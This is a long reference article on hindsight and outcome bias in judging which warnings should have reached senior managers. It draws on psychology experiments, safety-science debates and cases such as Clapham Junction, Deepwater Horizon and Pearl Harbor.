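# Hindsight Bias in Judging Which Warnings Should Have Reached the Top

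## How knowing the outcome changes the judgement of a warning

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know how something turned out, to overrate how foreseeable it was. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, in settings from elections to medical diagnosis. It has practical consequences after accidents, when inquiries, lawyers and journalists search the files for the memo, e-mail or alarm that foretold the harm. In a large organisation they usually find one, and they then say that the people at the top had a warning and ignored it.

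One of the first cases in the research is that of Carl Cletus Bowles, a murderer and bank robber serving a life sentence at the Oregon State Penitentiary. In the spring of 1974 the prison gave him an overnight pass under a scheme meant to keep convicts in touch with the outside world. He absconded and later kidnapped and probably murdered a couple. A local newspaper wrote that his record, "as we read it now, shows that he could not be trusted". The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1974) pointed out in *Hindsight* that Bowles had been a model prisoner. Once he had run, his good behaviour took on a different meaning from the one it would have had if he had come back.

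The newspaper may still have been right. The dispute was over what a competent warden would have made of the record before the escape, with the records of all the other applicants on the same desk. A memo that surfaces after an explosion or a crash raises the same difficulty, which can be broken into four questions that documents can answer: how many similar warnings there were, what this one showed at the time, what checking it would have required, and where it stopped on its way up and by what rule.

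### Three parts of one bias, and a second bias beside it

In *Hindsight Bias*, a review of a field that by then had more than 800 papers, Roese and Vohs (2012) divide the bias into three parts. The first is distorted memory, in which people misremember their earlier estimate and think they predicted the event. The second is felt inevitability, a belief about the world, that the event had to happen. The third is felt foreseeability, a belief about oneself, that one knew or could have known it would happen. These parts can occur separately. For example, a plant manager may believe that a corroded pipe was bound to burst and also that nobody could have foreseen it.

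Roese and Vohs offer an explanation for some contradictory findings on hindsight bias. People who feel they controlled a situation tend to play down how foreseeable a failure was, which spares them blame, while bystanders tend to play it up, which makes their own judgement look good. After an accident, the managers who received a warning memo are in the first group and the reporters who found it are in the second, so neither is well placed to judge how the memo looked on the day it arrived.

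Hindsight bias probably comes from ordinary learning. When people hear an outcome, they connect it to what they already know. They recall facts that fit the outcome more easily than facts that do not, and form a causal story from them. The bias is larger when the story is better. A warning memo is unusually easy to build such a story around because it has an author, a date and a superior who failed to act.

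Roese and Vohs distinguish between using knowledge gained afterwards to make decisions about the present and future, which is appropriate, and using it to judge someone who did not have it, which causes error. For example, a doctor should use today's X-ray, which shows a tumour plainly, to treat the patient, but not to judge a colleague who read an earlier X-ray on which the tumour was fainter.

Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision-maker knew. It is separate from hindsight bias, which is a wrong estimate of how probable the outcome was beforehand. A juror could accept that a failure had looked like a one-in-fifty chance, and so be free of hindsight bias, but still mark the manager down because the failure happened. The two errors usually occur together in disputes over warnings, but they need different corrections.

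### The experiments

The founding evidence comes from three experiments in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). In the first, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. The passages covered the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, a near-riot in Atlanta, and two cases from psychotherapy notes. A "before" group did not learn how the event ended. Four "after" groups each read that a different one of four possible outcomes had occurred, so three of these groups read a false ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

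In all 24 comparisons across six runs of Fischhoff's experiment, people who believed an outcome had happened rated it more probable than the "before" group did. The average shift was 10.8 percentage points. Students who did not know the ending gave the British a 33.8 per cent chance of victory, while those who had read of a British victory gave it 57.2 per cent. On average, reporting an outcome about doubled the odds that people assigned to it. At that rate, a failure that looked like a 10 per cent risk beforehand would look like an 18 per cent risk afterwards. The odds rose by a larger factor for outcomes that had seemed unlikely, as disasters usually do, though no outcome in the study started below 6 per cent.

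Another result from the same experiment matters more for reading old memos. The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. All of them read the same statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", but students who were given no ending rated it 4.28, those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. Outcome knowledge had changed which facts looked like signal (facts that bear on what is coming) and which looked like noise (the surrounding facts that do not). An investigator who reads a file after an accident sorts its facts in the same way, and the distinction seems to have been in the file all along.

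As Fischhoff conceded, this first experiment does not prove an error, because an outcome is evidence. Someone who learns that the Gurkhas won has learned something about mountain warfare and may be right to revise their estimate. In the other two experiments, students had to make judgements in which the outcome should play no part. In Experiment 2, 80 students read the passages with an ending and tried to answer as if they had not known it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average, and higher than the "before" estimates in 13 of 16 cases. In Experiment 3, 94 students had to predict other students' answers. Those who knew an ending overestimated what uninformed students would have said by 8.7 points, with overestimates in 14 of 16 cases. This task is close to that of an inquiry, which must decide what somebody who did not know the outcome could have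 seen.

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects judgements of negligence. One group took part in a mock administrative hearing on whether a city should pay for a precaution against a river flood. Three quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense. Another group got parallel material presented as a trial after the flood, and 57 per cent found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. The second group also gave higher estimates of the flood's probability. Part of the gap could come from the change of setting, since spending public money and compensating a victim are different tasks. But real inquiries differ from budget meetings in the same way, so a manager who has to answer for a decision faces the combined effect of hindsight and setting.

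Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, isolated the other error, judging a decision by its result. In five studies, undergraduates read about medical decisions and money gambles, along with their results. They understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, so the outcome was no further evidence of the decision's quality. They still rated the thinking as better, and the person as more competent, when things turned out well. Those whom the researchers asked said that outcomes should not count in such ratings, but outcomes influenced their ratings too.

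Outcome bias also affects judgements made before any accident. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley gave people accounts of a manager running an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same choices in each account, but the mission succeeded, failed, or had a near miss (it escaped failure by luck). Participants rated the manager in the near-miss account about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed. People who had learned of earlier near misses also went on to choose the riskier option themselves. Because people judge events by their outcomes, they tend to take a stuck valve that happens to hurt nobody as proof that the plant can cope. After an explosion years later, investigators will see the same event as the warning that everyone ignored.

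Hindsight bias does not excuse every failure to act on a warning, because people may have underestimated the danger beforehand. The National Academies' *Post-Incident Retrospective Process Assessment*, a chapter on investigating chemical accidents, tells investigators to weigh the possibility that hindsight is inflating their estimate of the danger against the possibility that optimism deflated the estimate made before the accident. If a safety review assumed that every alarm would work and every operator would follow the procedure, the later, higher estimate may be the better one.

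### How large the effect is, and whether it replicates

Researchers usually express such effects as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Two meta-analyses have pooled the literature. *The Hindsight Bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) found a mean correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault and colleagues, 2004) found a *d* of 0.39 across 95 studies. Both averages are modest for such a well-known bias, and published studies probably overstate the effect because null results are harder to publish.

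Direct replications of the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated Experiment 2 with 890 people and found a mean *d* of 0.60. In another study, they repeated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff with 608 people and found 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. Seda and colleagues (2025), in a preprint also called *Hindsight Bias*, preregistered a direct replication of Experiment 2 with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between judgements with and without the outcome. When they pooled all comparisons in an exploratory analysis, they got a *d* of 0.12. (The interval they print, 0.07 to 0.37, is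 not centred on that figure, so one of the numbers is probably wrong.) Pinto (2024) also reports a null result, but the passage FORRT quotes from it is almost identical to the abstract by Seda and colleagues, and both studies add a question about depressive symptoms, so the two may describe the same data. Until someone shows otherwise, it is safer to count them as one failure.

Chen's team and Seda's team repeated the same experiment, so a different choice of task does not explain the gap between their results. Sample size explains some of it. If Seda's team divided their participants evenly between a control group and four outcome groups, each group held about 86 people. Groups of that size would detect an effect of 0.60 nearly every time, but an effect of 0.2 only about one time in four. The Brazilian result is therefore evidence against an effect as large as Chen's team found, at least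 for that population and those texts, but it is weak evidence against a small one. Translation, culture and the choice of passage could all matter. In the original Experiment 2, the effect varied a good deal by passage. On the Gurkha text, students who tried to ignore being told of a British victory put its probability at 29.8 per cent, against 29.4 per cent for those who had not been told of it. Fischhoff attributed the weak result to sampling error, which is plausible with groups of 15 to 20 people.

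Hindsight bias is real, but its size is uncertain and probably modest. Besides Experiment 2, the evidence includes a different kind of study, in which people record a prediction and later try to recall it. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events on the trips were. Afterwards, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Still, a shift of ten points is too small to make an obscure memo seem obvious. Safety scientists such as Sidney Dekker base much of their case against blame on this psychology, so they need more support than the average laboratory effect provides. Some of it may come from outcome bias, and some comes from the way investigators find the memo, which would mislead even an unbiased judge.

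### What reduces the bias

Telling people to disregard the outcome does very little. In Experiment 2, this instruction brought the average shift down from 10.8 points to 9.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, an overview of the first thirty years of research, report that warning people about the bias has also had limited success and that a sizeable reduction typically takes great effort. Kamin and Rachlinski tried a debiasing procedure on some of their mock jurors, and it made no significant difference.

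The remedy with the best record is to make people explain how things could have gone differently. In a 1988 study by Hal Arkes and colleagues, which Roese and Vohs describe, physicians read a list of symptoms and several possible diagnoses, and then learned which diagnosis was correct. Those who first had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be true showed less hindsight bias, though they still showed some. The method can also backfire. If people must produce many alternatives, the effort convinces them that the alternatives were far-fetched, and the bias grows, so Roese and Vohs advise stopping at two or three. The bias also grows when the imagined alternative supplies a neat cause for what happened, such as "If the director had read the memo, the tank would not have burst." People running an inquiry usually think of this kind of alternative first.

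Experience does not reliably protect people from hindsight bias. The earlier of the two meta-analyses found less bias among experts, but the later one, which had more studies and a stricter definition of expertise, found no relation between expertise and bias.

Other proposals seek evidence from people who do not know the outcome, rather than trying to correct the judge's thinking. Fischhoff suggested disguising the Bowles file, sending it to other wardens and asking whether they would have issued the pass. For chemical plants, the National Academies recommend checking whether similar facilities' safety analyses had foreseen the same chain of events. If they had, hindsight is less of a worry, and if none had, investigators should be wary of it. Both tests are sensible, but both can mislead. A warden who is sent a single file will guess that something went wrong with it, and he reads it without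 the other files it came with. A whole industry can also overlook the same danger, in which case the comparison shows that the failure was common but not whether it was excusable.

Written predictions help because they show what somebody thought at the time. It is less clear whether keeping them also removes the bias. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* quotes a 2026 paper in which Hartmut Blank and colleagues observe that scientists have largely taken for granted that recording their predictions protects them from hindsight bias.

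### Counting the warnings that nobody remembers

The remaining problem is one of counting. When a warning reaches someone who can escalate it (pass it to a person with more authority), they either do so or hold it back, and harm either follows or does not.

| | Harm follows | No harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning goes up** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Warning stays below** | Miss | Correct rejection |

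The base rate is the share of warnings of a given kind that precede real harm. The threshold is the level of evidence or severity at which a warning is passed up. Lowering the threshold sends up more warnings of both kinds, those that precede harm and those that don't, so an organisation that wants fewer misses must accept more false alarms unless it can make the warnings more informative. An inquiry begins with an accident, so it examines only warnings that preceded harm. In most organisations, far more warnings are followed by no harm, and nobody convenes a panel to study those.

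Suppose that the staff of an industrial company file 600 warnings in ten years, ten about each of 60 hazards, such as a sticking valve, a tired night shift and a cracked weld. Then the weld fails and people die. Investigators search the files for "weld" and find ten warnings over ten years, some well written and one perhaps addressed to the chief executive. Newspapers then report that the company ignored warnings for a decade.

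If the valve, the night shift or any of the 57 other hazards had caused the accident instead, the search would have found ten warnings about that hazard too. Finding ten about the weld therefore does not show that the weld stood out from the rest. A director who had read all 600 warnings the day before would have had no reason, from the numbers, to pick the weld, since one warning in 60 was about it, the same share as for every other hazard. If all 600 warnings seemed equally serious, a threshold low enough to bring the ten about the weld to the board would also have brought up the other 590.

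Forty warnings about the weld, by contrast, would have stood out to anyone who kept a tally, even without knowing the outcome. The other 59 hazards would share 560 warnings, or between nine and ten each, so the weld would have drawn about four times the usual number. Some variation is normal, but if warnings fell at random at an average of ten per hazard, the busiest of the 60 hazards would typically receive about 18, far fewer than forty.

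A count of forty may be weak evidence, because the warnings could reflect one persistent engineer or a month when management asked everyone to report on welds. Ten warnings can also be damning if one of them contains a measurement, such as one showing that a crack had grown by half since the last inspection, while the other 590 express only unease. And if an ultrasonic test of the weld would have taken an afternoon, the company had less excuse for waiting for strong evidence.

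## The safety-science case against the story of the ignored memo, and the replies

The hindsight bias that psychologists have measured is too small to explain by itself why an old memo looks so damning. Safety scientists argue that investigators also create the story of the ignored memo by the way they assemble documents, which did not form that story for the people living through the events. They developed this argument from accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medicine, mostly to stop inquiries from blaming pilots, operators and anaesthetists. They say it applies to managers too, and much of the dispute is about whether it should.

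### Turner and the incubation period

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied eleven years of inquiry reports on British accidents and disasters. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), he described an incubation stage in which events that contradict an organisation's beliefs about its own safety accumulate unnoticed, until a precipitating event, such as a fire or a collapse, exposes them all at once. He developed the idea in his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978).

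Turner argued that organisations have limited attention. Signals of danger that look obvious afterwards seemed minor beforehand, or even a distraction from more pressing work. Roberta Wohlstetter had already made a similar point about the signals before Pearl Harbor, and Diane Vaughan later found that NASA had come to treat repeated warning signs on the space shuttle as normal.

Turner also described how a problem is ill-structured before a disaster, meaning that nobody has defined it, and how the inquiry's recommendations then give it a definite form that the organisation can absorb. Anyone who reads the files after that already knows the definition. For example, if a maintenance log from before the weld failed contains the entry "damp patch under joint, wiped up", a reader would now take it as a report of a crack.

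The weakness of Turner's idea is that people can date an incubation period only after the disaster that ends it. He drew on inquiries into disasters, so his evidence leaves out the years in which odd events piled up and no disaster followed.

### What the people involved could see

Turner wrote mainly about organisations. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) applied a similar idea, which they called local rationality, to individuals. It holds that people's actions made sense to them given their knowledge, goals and attention at the time. They based it on Herbert Simon's argument that the human mind is very small compared with the problems it has to solve, so people settle for methods that work well enough.

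After an accident, investigators can usually show that the crucial information was physically present, but under this principle, its presence doesn't mean that somebody should have grasped it. Woods and colleagues call that common inference a myth, because picking the few relevant facts out of a large field of data is hard in itself.

They describe an airliner climbing at night in bad weather in 1991 when its displays began to fill with warnings. The crew had to sort out 54 messages, many contradictory, about oil pressure, flaps, an air leak and other faults. The aircraft had a serious fire around the wing and the engine mounting, but none of the messages was about a fire. The four pilots worked through more than twenty emergency checklists, suspected an engine that was in fact running normally, and landed safely. They learned of the fire from air traffic control as the aircraft rolled down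 the runway. The first message had reported overheating around engine one. Anyone who knows about the fire will pick out that message, and if the aircraft had crashed, people would probably have said that the crew had missed it.

Following up a warning also causes delay and expense, which reviews seldom mention. Woods and colleagues give the example of anaesthetists who notice a small oddity in a patient's history. Some let it pass, because checking would hold up the operating schedule. Others order tests for every minor sign, but these rarely find anything, run up costs and annoy the surgeons. If a patient comes to harm after an anaesthetist lets an oddity pass, reviewers can easily call the decision an error without asking how much pressure there was to keep the operations moving.

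### How investigators misuse a record

*Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (Dekker, 2002) examines the people who investigate accidents rather than the people involved in them. One of its main examples is the official report on American Airlines Flight 965, which flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995.

Shortly before the crash, the controller offered the crew a different runway. The captain and first officer accepted it in a four-second exchange, in which the first officer said they would "have to scramble to get down". The investigators concluded that the crew had been hurrying. They based this on the exchange, the flight's late departure from Miami, and the captain's request about ten minutes earlier that the first officer keep the speed up in the descent.

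Dekker first objects that the investigators took these remarks out of context. They were spread over more than half an hour of flying. The pilots had particular reasons for each remark at the time, and between remarks they did other things and revised their view of the situation. With those stretches cut out, a reader cannot tell whether the remarks belong together.

Dekker's second complaint is about the label. The investigators thought of "hurry" because they knew that the flight had left almost two hours late and had ended on a mountainside. The label then guided their search for evidence, and they treated what they found as proof of it. Dekker calls the result a set of tautologies. The label "ignored warnings" can lead to the same circular reasoning. Suppose investigators find an e-mail about corrosion, a complaint about night staffing from two years later and an audit note on overdue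 repairs from the year after that. A different person wrote each one, about a different problem and to a different manager. Grouped under one heading, they look like the same warning repeated with growing urgency.

Dekker shows that the label was unproven at Cali, not that it was wrong. "Scramble to get down" is fairly direct evidence of haste. Investigators could test such a label by also collecting the remarks and actions that do not fit it, and Dekker's complaint is strongest where they have not done this.

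Investigators also work backwards from the crash and list the points where a different action would have prevented it. After a 1994 airliner crash at Charlotte, for instance, American investigators calculated that the aircraft could have survived the wind if the pilots had held the nose at 15 degrees, set the thrust to a particular value and raised the landing gear on schedule. Dekker accepts that this exercise can help prevent the next crash. But it does not explain what the pilots did, and it turns a confused situation into a series of simple choices, each of which they seem to have got wrong.

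The third misuse Dekker describes is matching conduct to a rule that investigators find afterwards. The Cali report faulted one pilot for breaking procedure by making a computer entry without first verifying it and getting his colleague's approval. Large organisations have so many rules that investigators will nearly always find one that somebody broke. People also depart from procedures on days when nothing goes wrong, so a breach does not distinguish the day of the accident from other days. If no written rule fits, investigators can appeal to an unwritten standard such as "good airmanship". An inquiry into a company might likewise appeal to a general duty to speak up.

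### Rebuilding the situation as it unfolded

Dekker proposes a procedure in five steps to replace these habits:

1. Set out the events in order, in the language of the work itself. "The captain accepted runway 19" is a good entry, and "the crew lost awareness of the situation" is a bad one, because it already contains a verdict.
2. Divide a long sequence into episodes, and explain why the account starts where it does. No accident has a natural beginning, so the choice of one needs a reason.
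3. Work out, for each episode, what the aircraft or plant was doing and what information about it was available.
4. Establish what the people were trying to achieve, what they knew and where they were directing their attention. This separates the information they could have noticed from the information that was merely present.
5. Only then describe the events in general terms, such as a conflict between goals, and tie each term to the evidence so that others can check it.

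To apply the procedure to a warning memo, an investigator would start by listing everything that reached the recipient that month, including the memo, in order of arrival, along with the decisions he was working on. Offices leave less complete records than cockpits with flight recorders, though agendas, minutes and mail logs can fill some of the gaps. Dekker calls the result a tentative match, open to revision when new evidence comes in.

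Investigators' expectations affect any method, including this one. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and the Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel studied eight investigation manuals and argued that each rests on assumptions about how accidents happen, which steer investigators towards certain causes. Woods and colleagues, citing earlier work by Hollnagel, admit that this applies to their own field. Social scientists tend to find social and technical causes for an incident, while reliability engineers point to others. Similarly, an investigator who sets out to learn why a decision made sense will probably find that it did.

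### Clapham Junction: an inquiry that allowed for hindsight

On 12 December 1988 a crowded commuter train ran into the back of a stationary one near Clapham Junction in London and then struck a third. The crash killed 35 people. During rewiring work two weeks earlier, a technician had left an old wire loose in a relay room. The wire touched a terminal and fed current to a signal, so the signal did not turn red behind the stationary train.

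Hidden, the barrister who led the inquiry, was aware of the problem that Dekker would later describe. In *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (1989), he wrote that he had tried to keep in mind the dangers of "the powerful beam of hindsight", which has "a lens which can distort". He then found failures at successive levels of the signalling department. The Herald counted 93 recommendations to British Rail, the government and the rescue services.

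Hidden's strongest evidence dated from before the crash. In November 1985, signals failed at Oxted and East Croydon after new work came into use. A manager identified the testing of new work as the problem, and British Rail planned a new instruction on testing, a regional testing team and a trained group of testers. The instruction, SL-53, required an independent wire count, in which someone other than the installer counts the wires and checks them against the design. The man appointed to raise the standard of testing trained no testers in almost two years. Another engineer, who never read SL-53, drafted a test certificate that implied staff were following it, although he knew they were not.

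A further warning came in 1988. After an incident at Queenstown Road, an internal report found that the tester had prepared no plan and had not tested how the equipment functioned. His managers put this down to one man's "sloppy methods" and investigated no further. In November, when the technician finished the work that caused the crash, nobody did a wire count, although the testing engineer on duty had the time and the staff to do one.

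Dekker's complaint about rules found after an accident has little force here, because British Rail had written SL-53 in response to this hazard and the people responsible for testing had received it. Local rationality still helps to explain what they did. Staff were working seven-day weeks, a reorganisation had put several managers into unfamiliar jobs, and ignoring SL-53 was normal in the region. Hidden recorded all of this and gave people credit for hard work, but still criticised them.

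### Does local rationality excuse everything?

Dekker writes that what people do has to make sense to them, since otherwise they would not do it. If this holds for every action, the principle covers careless people as well as careful ones, and no evidence could count against it. It therefore cannot show that a particular manager was right to hold back a particular warning.

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, identify the same difficulty in their own research. A researcher cannot tell afterwards, from actions alone, whether people acted reasonably on mistaken beliefs or unreasonably on correct ones. To infer beliefs from actions, the researcher has to assume that people acted reasonably. That assumption is fair in a study of beliefs, but an inquiry that adopts it cannot then present it as a finding. Testimony does not settle the matter either,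 because a witness who says "I could not have known" tells the inquiry more about his state of mind after the accident than before it.

Woods and colleagues reply that explaining conduct by the principle does not mean approving of it, and that some judgements are still clearly wrong. They ask anyone who says a person made an error to state the standard that person failed to meet. They prefer the neutral observer standard, in which investigators ask people with similar experience, who ideally don't know the outcome, what they would have thought or done at each stage. This is close to Fischhoff's idea of sending a disguised prison file to other wardens.

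Woods and colleagues use the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, probably in part because of a mode error. In a mode error, a pilot gives the automatic system an instruction that would be right in one setting while the system is in another. After the crash, people in the industry pointed to several earlier flights on which pilots had made similar mistakes without disaster. Woods and colleagues argue that these precursors (earlier events that share an accident's causes) suggest a fault in the design, because other trained pilots had made the same kind of mistake.

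The same precursors, though, count against anyone who had received reports of them and could have changed the design. At Clapham too, a neutral observer from the region might well have skipped the wire count, which makes the tester seem less unusual but reflects worse on his department. Taken seriously, the test often shifts criticism to people higher in the organisation.

### Executives have more time, and they design the filter

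Most of Dekker's examples come from cockpits, where people have minutes or seconds to act. A director who receives a warning in March about a plant that explodes in November has time to order a test or get an outside opinion. *Behind Human Error* itself gives grounds for this objection. Woods and colleagues say people's shortcuts are sensible under the constraints they face, but might not be without them. They also sympathise with operators who are responsible for an outcome but lack the authority to act as they think necessary, whereas a chief executive usually has both the responsibility and the authority.

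Woods and colleagues nevertheless extend the principle to managers and designers, who also have limited knowledge and conflicting goals. They recognise that this is awkward, and their book opens with a parable in which some "enlightened people" tell a crowd that the organisation, not the operator who entered the wrong number, was to blame for an explosion. The managers protest that they did not know what the consequences would be. When a small voice reminds the enlightened people that they have the benefit of hindsight, they do not know what to answer.

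A director cannot read 600 reports with care any more than a pilot can absorb 54 messages at once. A partial answer is that senior managers can decide which reports they receive, while the pilot has to work with the cockpit he is given. Managers build the filter (all the people, rules and measures that determine which warnings reach the board) over months or years, and they can change it. A director who never saw a warning may therefore be blameless for not acting on it and still have to answer for the filter that stopped it.

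At Clapham the arrangement was informal. The joint managing director of British Rail's railways told Hidden that when there were too few people for the work, "we curtail the work". The supervisor of the rewiring said the job would have gone ahead with whatever staff he had. Hidden accepted that the director believed what he said. On the director's evidence, a request to slow the project would have succeeded, but nobody in the department made one forcefully enough, because no one wanted to be the person who stopped the job. The director's belief was locally rational, but he was well placed to ask how often anyone had requested a delay.

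The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who has written books on several industrial disasters, objects that companies often fail to act on usable warnings for reasons they could have corrected. *Lessons from Longford* (2000) is about a 1998 explosion that killed two workers at an Esso gas plant in Victoria. A month earlier, equipment at the plant had become abnormally cold, as it did again on the day of the explosion. Nobody entered the first event in the company's incident-reporting system, which staff used mainly for injuries. Hopkins concludes that an organisation should decide in advance what kinds of event staff should report, and make sure somebody follows them up. His cases, like Turner's, ended in disaster, but his remedy avoids that limitation because a company that lists its warning events in advance chooses them without knowing the outcome, and can later count how many were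 false alarms.

### Safety work that hides danger

Rae and Alexander add an objection about where managers' beliefs come from. Probative blindness, as they define it, occurs when a safety activity gives people more confidence than its results justify. Managers who rely on such an activity may be sincere, and anyone reconstructing their outlook would find that they had good reason to feel safe, but their own organisation produced that reason.

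One of their four cases is the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. In April 2010 its crew had to test whether the cement in a well was holding back oil and gas. They lowered the pressure in the drill pipe and watched for a rise, which would mean that the cement was leaking. In three tests the pressure rose. The crew decided that the surrounding pipe was squeezing the drill pipe, which they called a "bladder effect". They then ran a revised test through a different line, where the pressure stayed low, and passed the well as sound although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. The well blew out, and 11 people died. The warning was recognizable without hindsight, because the crew had a criterion for passing the test before they began and the results did not meet it.

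In another case the warning disappeared on its way up. In February 2009 the Australian government announced subsidies for home insulation. At a meeting that month, industry representatives told officials that installers in New Zealand had died while fitting reflective foil. The officials then held risk workshops with outside consultants. The risk register they had finished by April no longer included training, competence or workplace safety. The consultants later said they were not experts in the risks and had only run the process, while the officials said they had relied on the consultants as experts. Four installers died between October 2009 and February 2010, two of them electrocuted when they used metal staples with the foil. After the first death, officials briefed the minister on the danger but advised against removing foil from the scheme. At the later inquiry, counsel asked the minister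 whether he should have found out how much risk remained. He answered that the briefing went on to mention proposals for managing it.

Rae and Alexander suggest that such things happen partly because people who expect a system to be safe tend to blame the test when it gives a bad result. They also suggest that organisations begin to treat completing the safety procedure as the goal, and that projects leave no time to deal with problems a check might reveal. They offer these causes as hypotheses, since they studied only well-documented failures and did not compare them with safety work that succeeded. They also say that the mechanisms are visible only in hindsight, but some seem detectable earlier. A reviewer could notice at the time that a team had repeated a test until it passed, or that a serious risk had disappeared between two drafts of a register.

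The objection changes how an inquiry should treat a board that says it received only good news. Reassuring reports help explain why the directors did nothing, but the inquiry must still ask whether the work behind those reports could have uncovered bad news, and whether the directors ever asked about that.

### Accountability that looks forward

Dekker answers the charge that he lets people off by arguing that there is more than one way to hold them to account. In *Just Culture* (2007) he contrasts backward-looking accountability, which means finding someone to blame for the harm, with forward-looking accountability, which means working out what has to change and who will be responsible for changing it. In the forward-looking kind, the people involved give a full account of what happened and help to put it right. He argues that punishment discourages people from reporting mistakes, so the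 organisation loses information it needs to prevent the next accident.

This argument is strong where warnings depend on people admitting their own errors. It is weaker for those who control which warnings get through, because they may have an interest in not hearing bad news, and the prospect of being held to account later gives them a reason to listen. British Rail's response to the failures of 1985 also shows that forward-looking accountability needs somebody to come back and check the result. British Rail set out what had to change and appointed someone to change it, but nobody checked whether he was doing so, and the wire counts the plan called for were still not being done when the signal failed at Clapham.

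### Four questions to put to each case

The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Both want to know what people could see at the time, and both think the organisation around those people deserves scrutiny. But they lack a common set of facts to look for when a warning turns up after an accident. The four questions raised at the start, after the Bowles case, are meant to identify such facts. They are this reference's own synthesis, and none of the writers discussed here proposes them as a set.

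**How many similar warnings were there, and how did they turn out?** Warnings should count as similar only if they would have looked alike at the time to a reader who did not know which one would matter. The answer is often incomplete, because organisations have little reason to keep warnings that came to nothing.

Dekker's objections apply most directly to the question of what a particular warning showed at the time. The investigator should read the whole document in its original wording, alongside whatever else the recipient had in front of him. A measurement that failed a limit set beforehand, as on the Deepwater Horizon, counts for much more than a phrase that fits the accident once someone knows how it happened.

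The cost of checking an ignored warning should include the cost of checking every other warning that looked equally serious. Suppose the company with 600 warnings in ten years expects one serious accident in that time, at a cost of $50 million. If a check costs $5,000, checking all 600 costs $3 million, which is worth spending if it gives even a one-in-sixteen chance of preventing the accident. If each check means closing the plant for a day at a cost of $100,000, the total is $60 million, which is more than the accident would cost, so money alone would not justify the checks.

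**Where did it stop, and by whose rule?** A warning may stop because an engineer judged it unfounded, because a form had no place for it, or because a manager had made clear that the job must go ahead. The rule may be unwritten, as it was at Clapham. Whoever made the rule, or knew of it and let it stand, had more time to think than the person who applied it. The answer therefore shows whose decision the inquiry should judge, and the first three questions apply to that decision as well.

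## Pearl Harbor and September 11: warnings among many reports

The description of warnings as signals lost in noise comes from a study of the attack on Pearl Harbor. On 7 December 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft struck the American fleet there and killed about 2,400 people. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for over a year, and many people concluded afterwards that somebody must have known the attack was coming. Some blamed the commanders in Hawaii, while others suspected President Roosevelt of letting it happen.

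Roberta Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military, offered a less sinister explanation in *Pearl Harbor* (1962). She concluded that the relevant reports had been available but lay among "a plethora of irrelevant ones", in a passage reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009). Signals that people later called unequivocal were ambiguous in December 1941, and good evidence supported every wrong reading of them. Wohlstetter worked entirely from public documents. The National Security Agency still held the book back for five years, according to The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*.

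### What pointed to Hawaii, and who had it

Three documents looked especially damning afterwards. According to an article from the Hoover Institution, a report written in Hawaii in March 1941 said that Japan might launch a surprise attack before declaring war. In late September, Tokyo told its consul-general in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report on the ships in each. On 5 November, Tokyo told its Washington embassy that any agreement with the United States had to be ready for signature by the 25th. American codebreakers read that message the same day, and *Catastrophe or Conspiracy*, a book chapter on the intercepts, calls the deadline suspiciously rigid.

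None of these documents said an attack on Hawaii was coming. The March report was a planning study and gave no date. Tokyo was collecting shipping reports from other ports as well as Honolulu. The November deadline suggested when the talks would fail, but not where Japan would strike. Tokyo had not told its diplomats about the plan, so their messages could not reveal it.

History News Network's article *Roberta Wohlstetter* notes that other intelligence suggested Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines as the target. Earlier alarms that came to nothing had also made America less alert. Some of the competing reports were correct. Washington expected Japan to attack in South-East Asia, and it did so within hours of Pearl Harbor. A sighting of troopships heading south was therefore a signal for anyone defending Malaya, even though it was noise for the defenders of Hawaii.

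The decoded messages went to the President and a small group of officials in Washington. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet at Pearl Harbor, was not in that group. He had asked for immediate word of all important developments, and Washington had promised it, but nobody sent him the message about the five areas of his harbour. On 27 November he did receive a more general "war warning", which named the Philippines, the Malay Peninsula and Borneo as likely targets.

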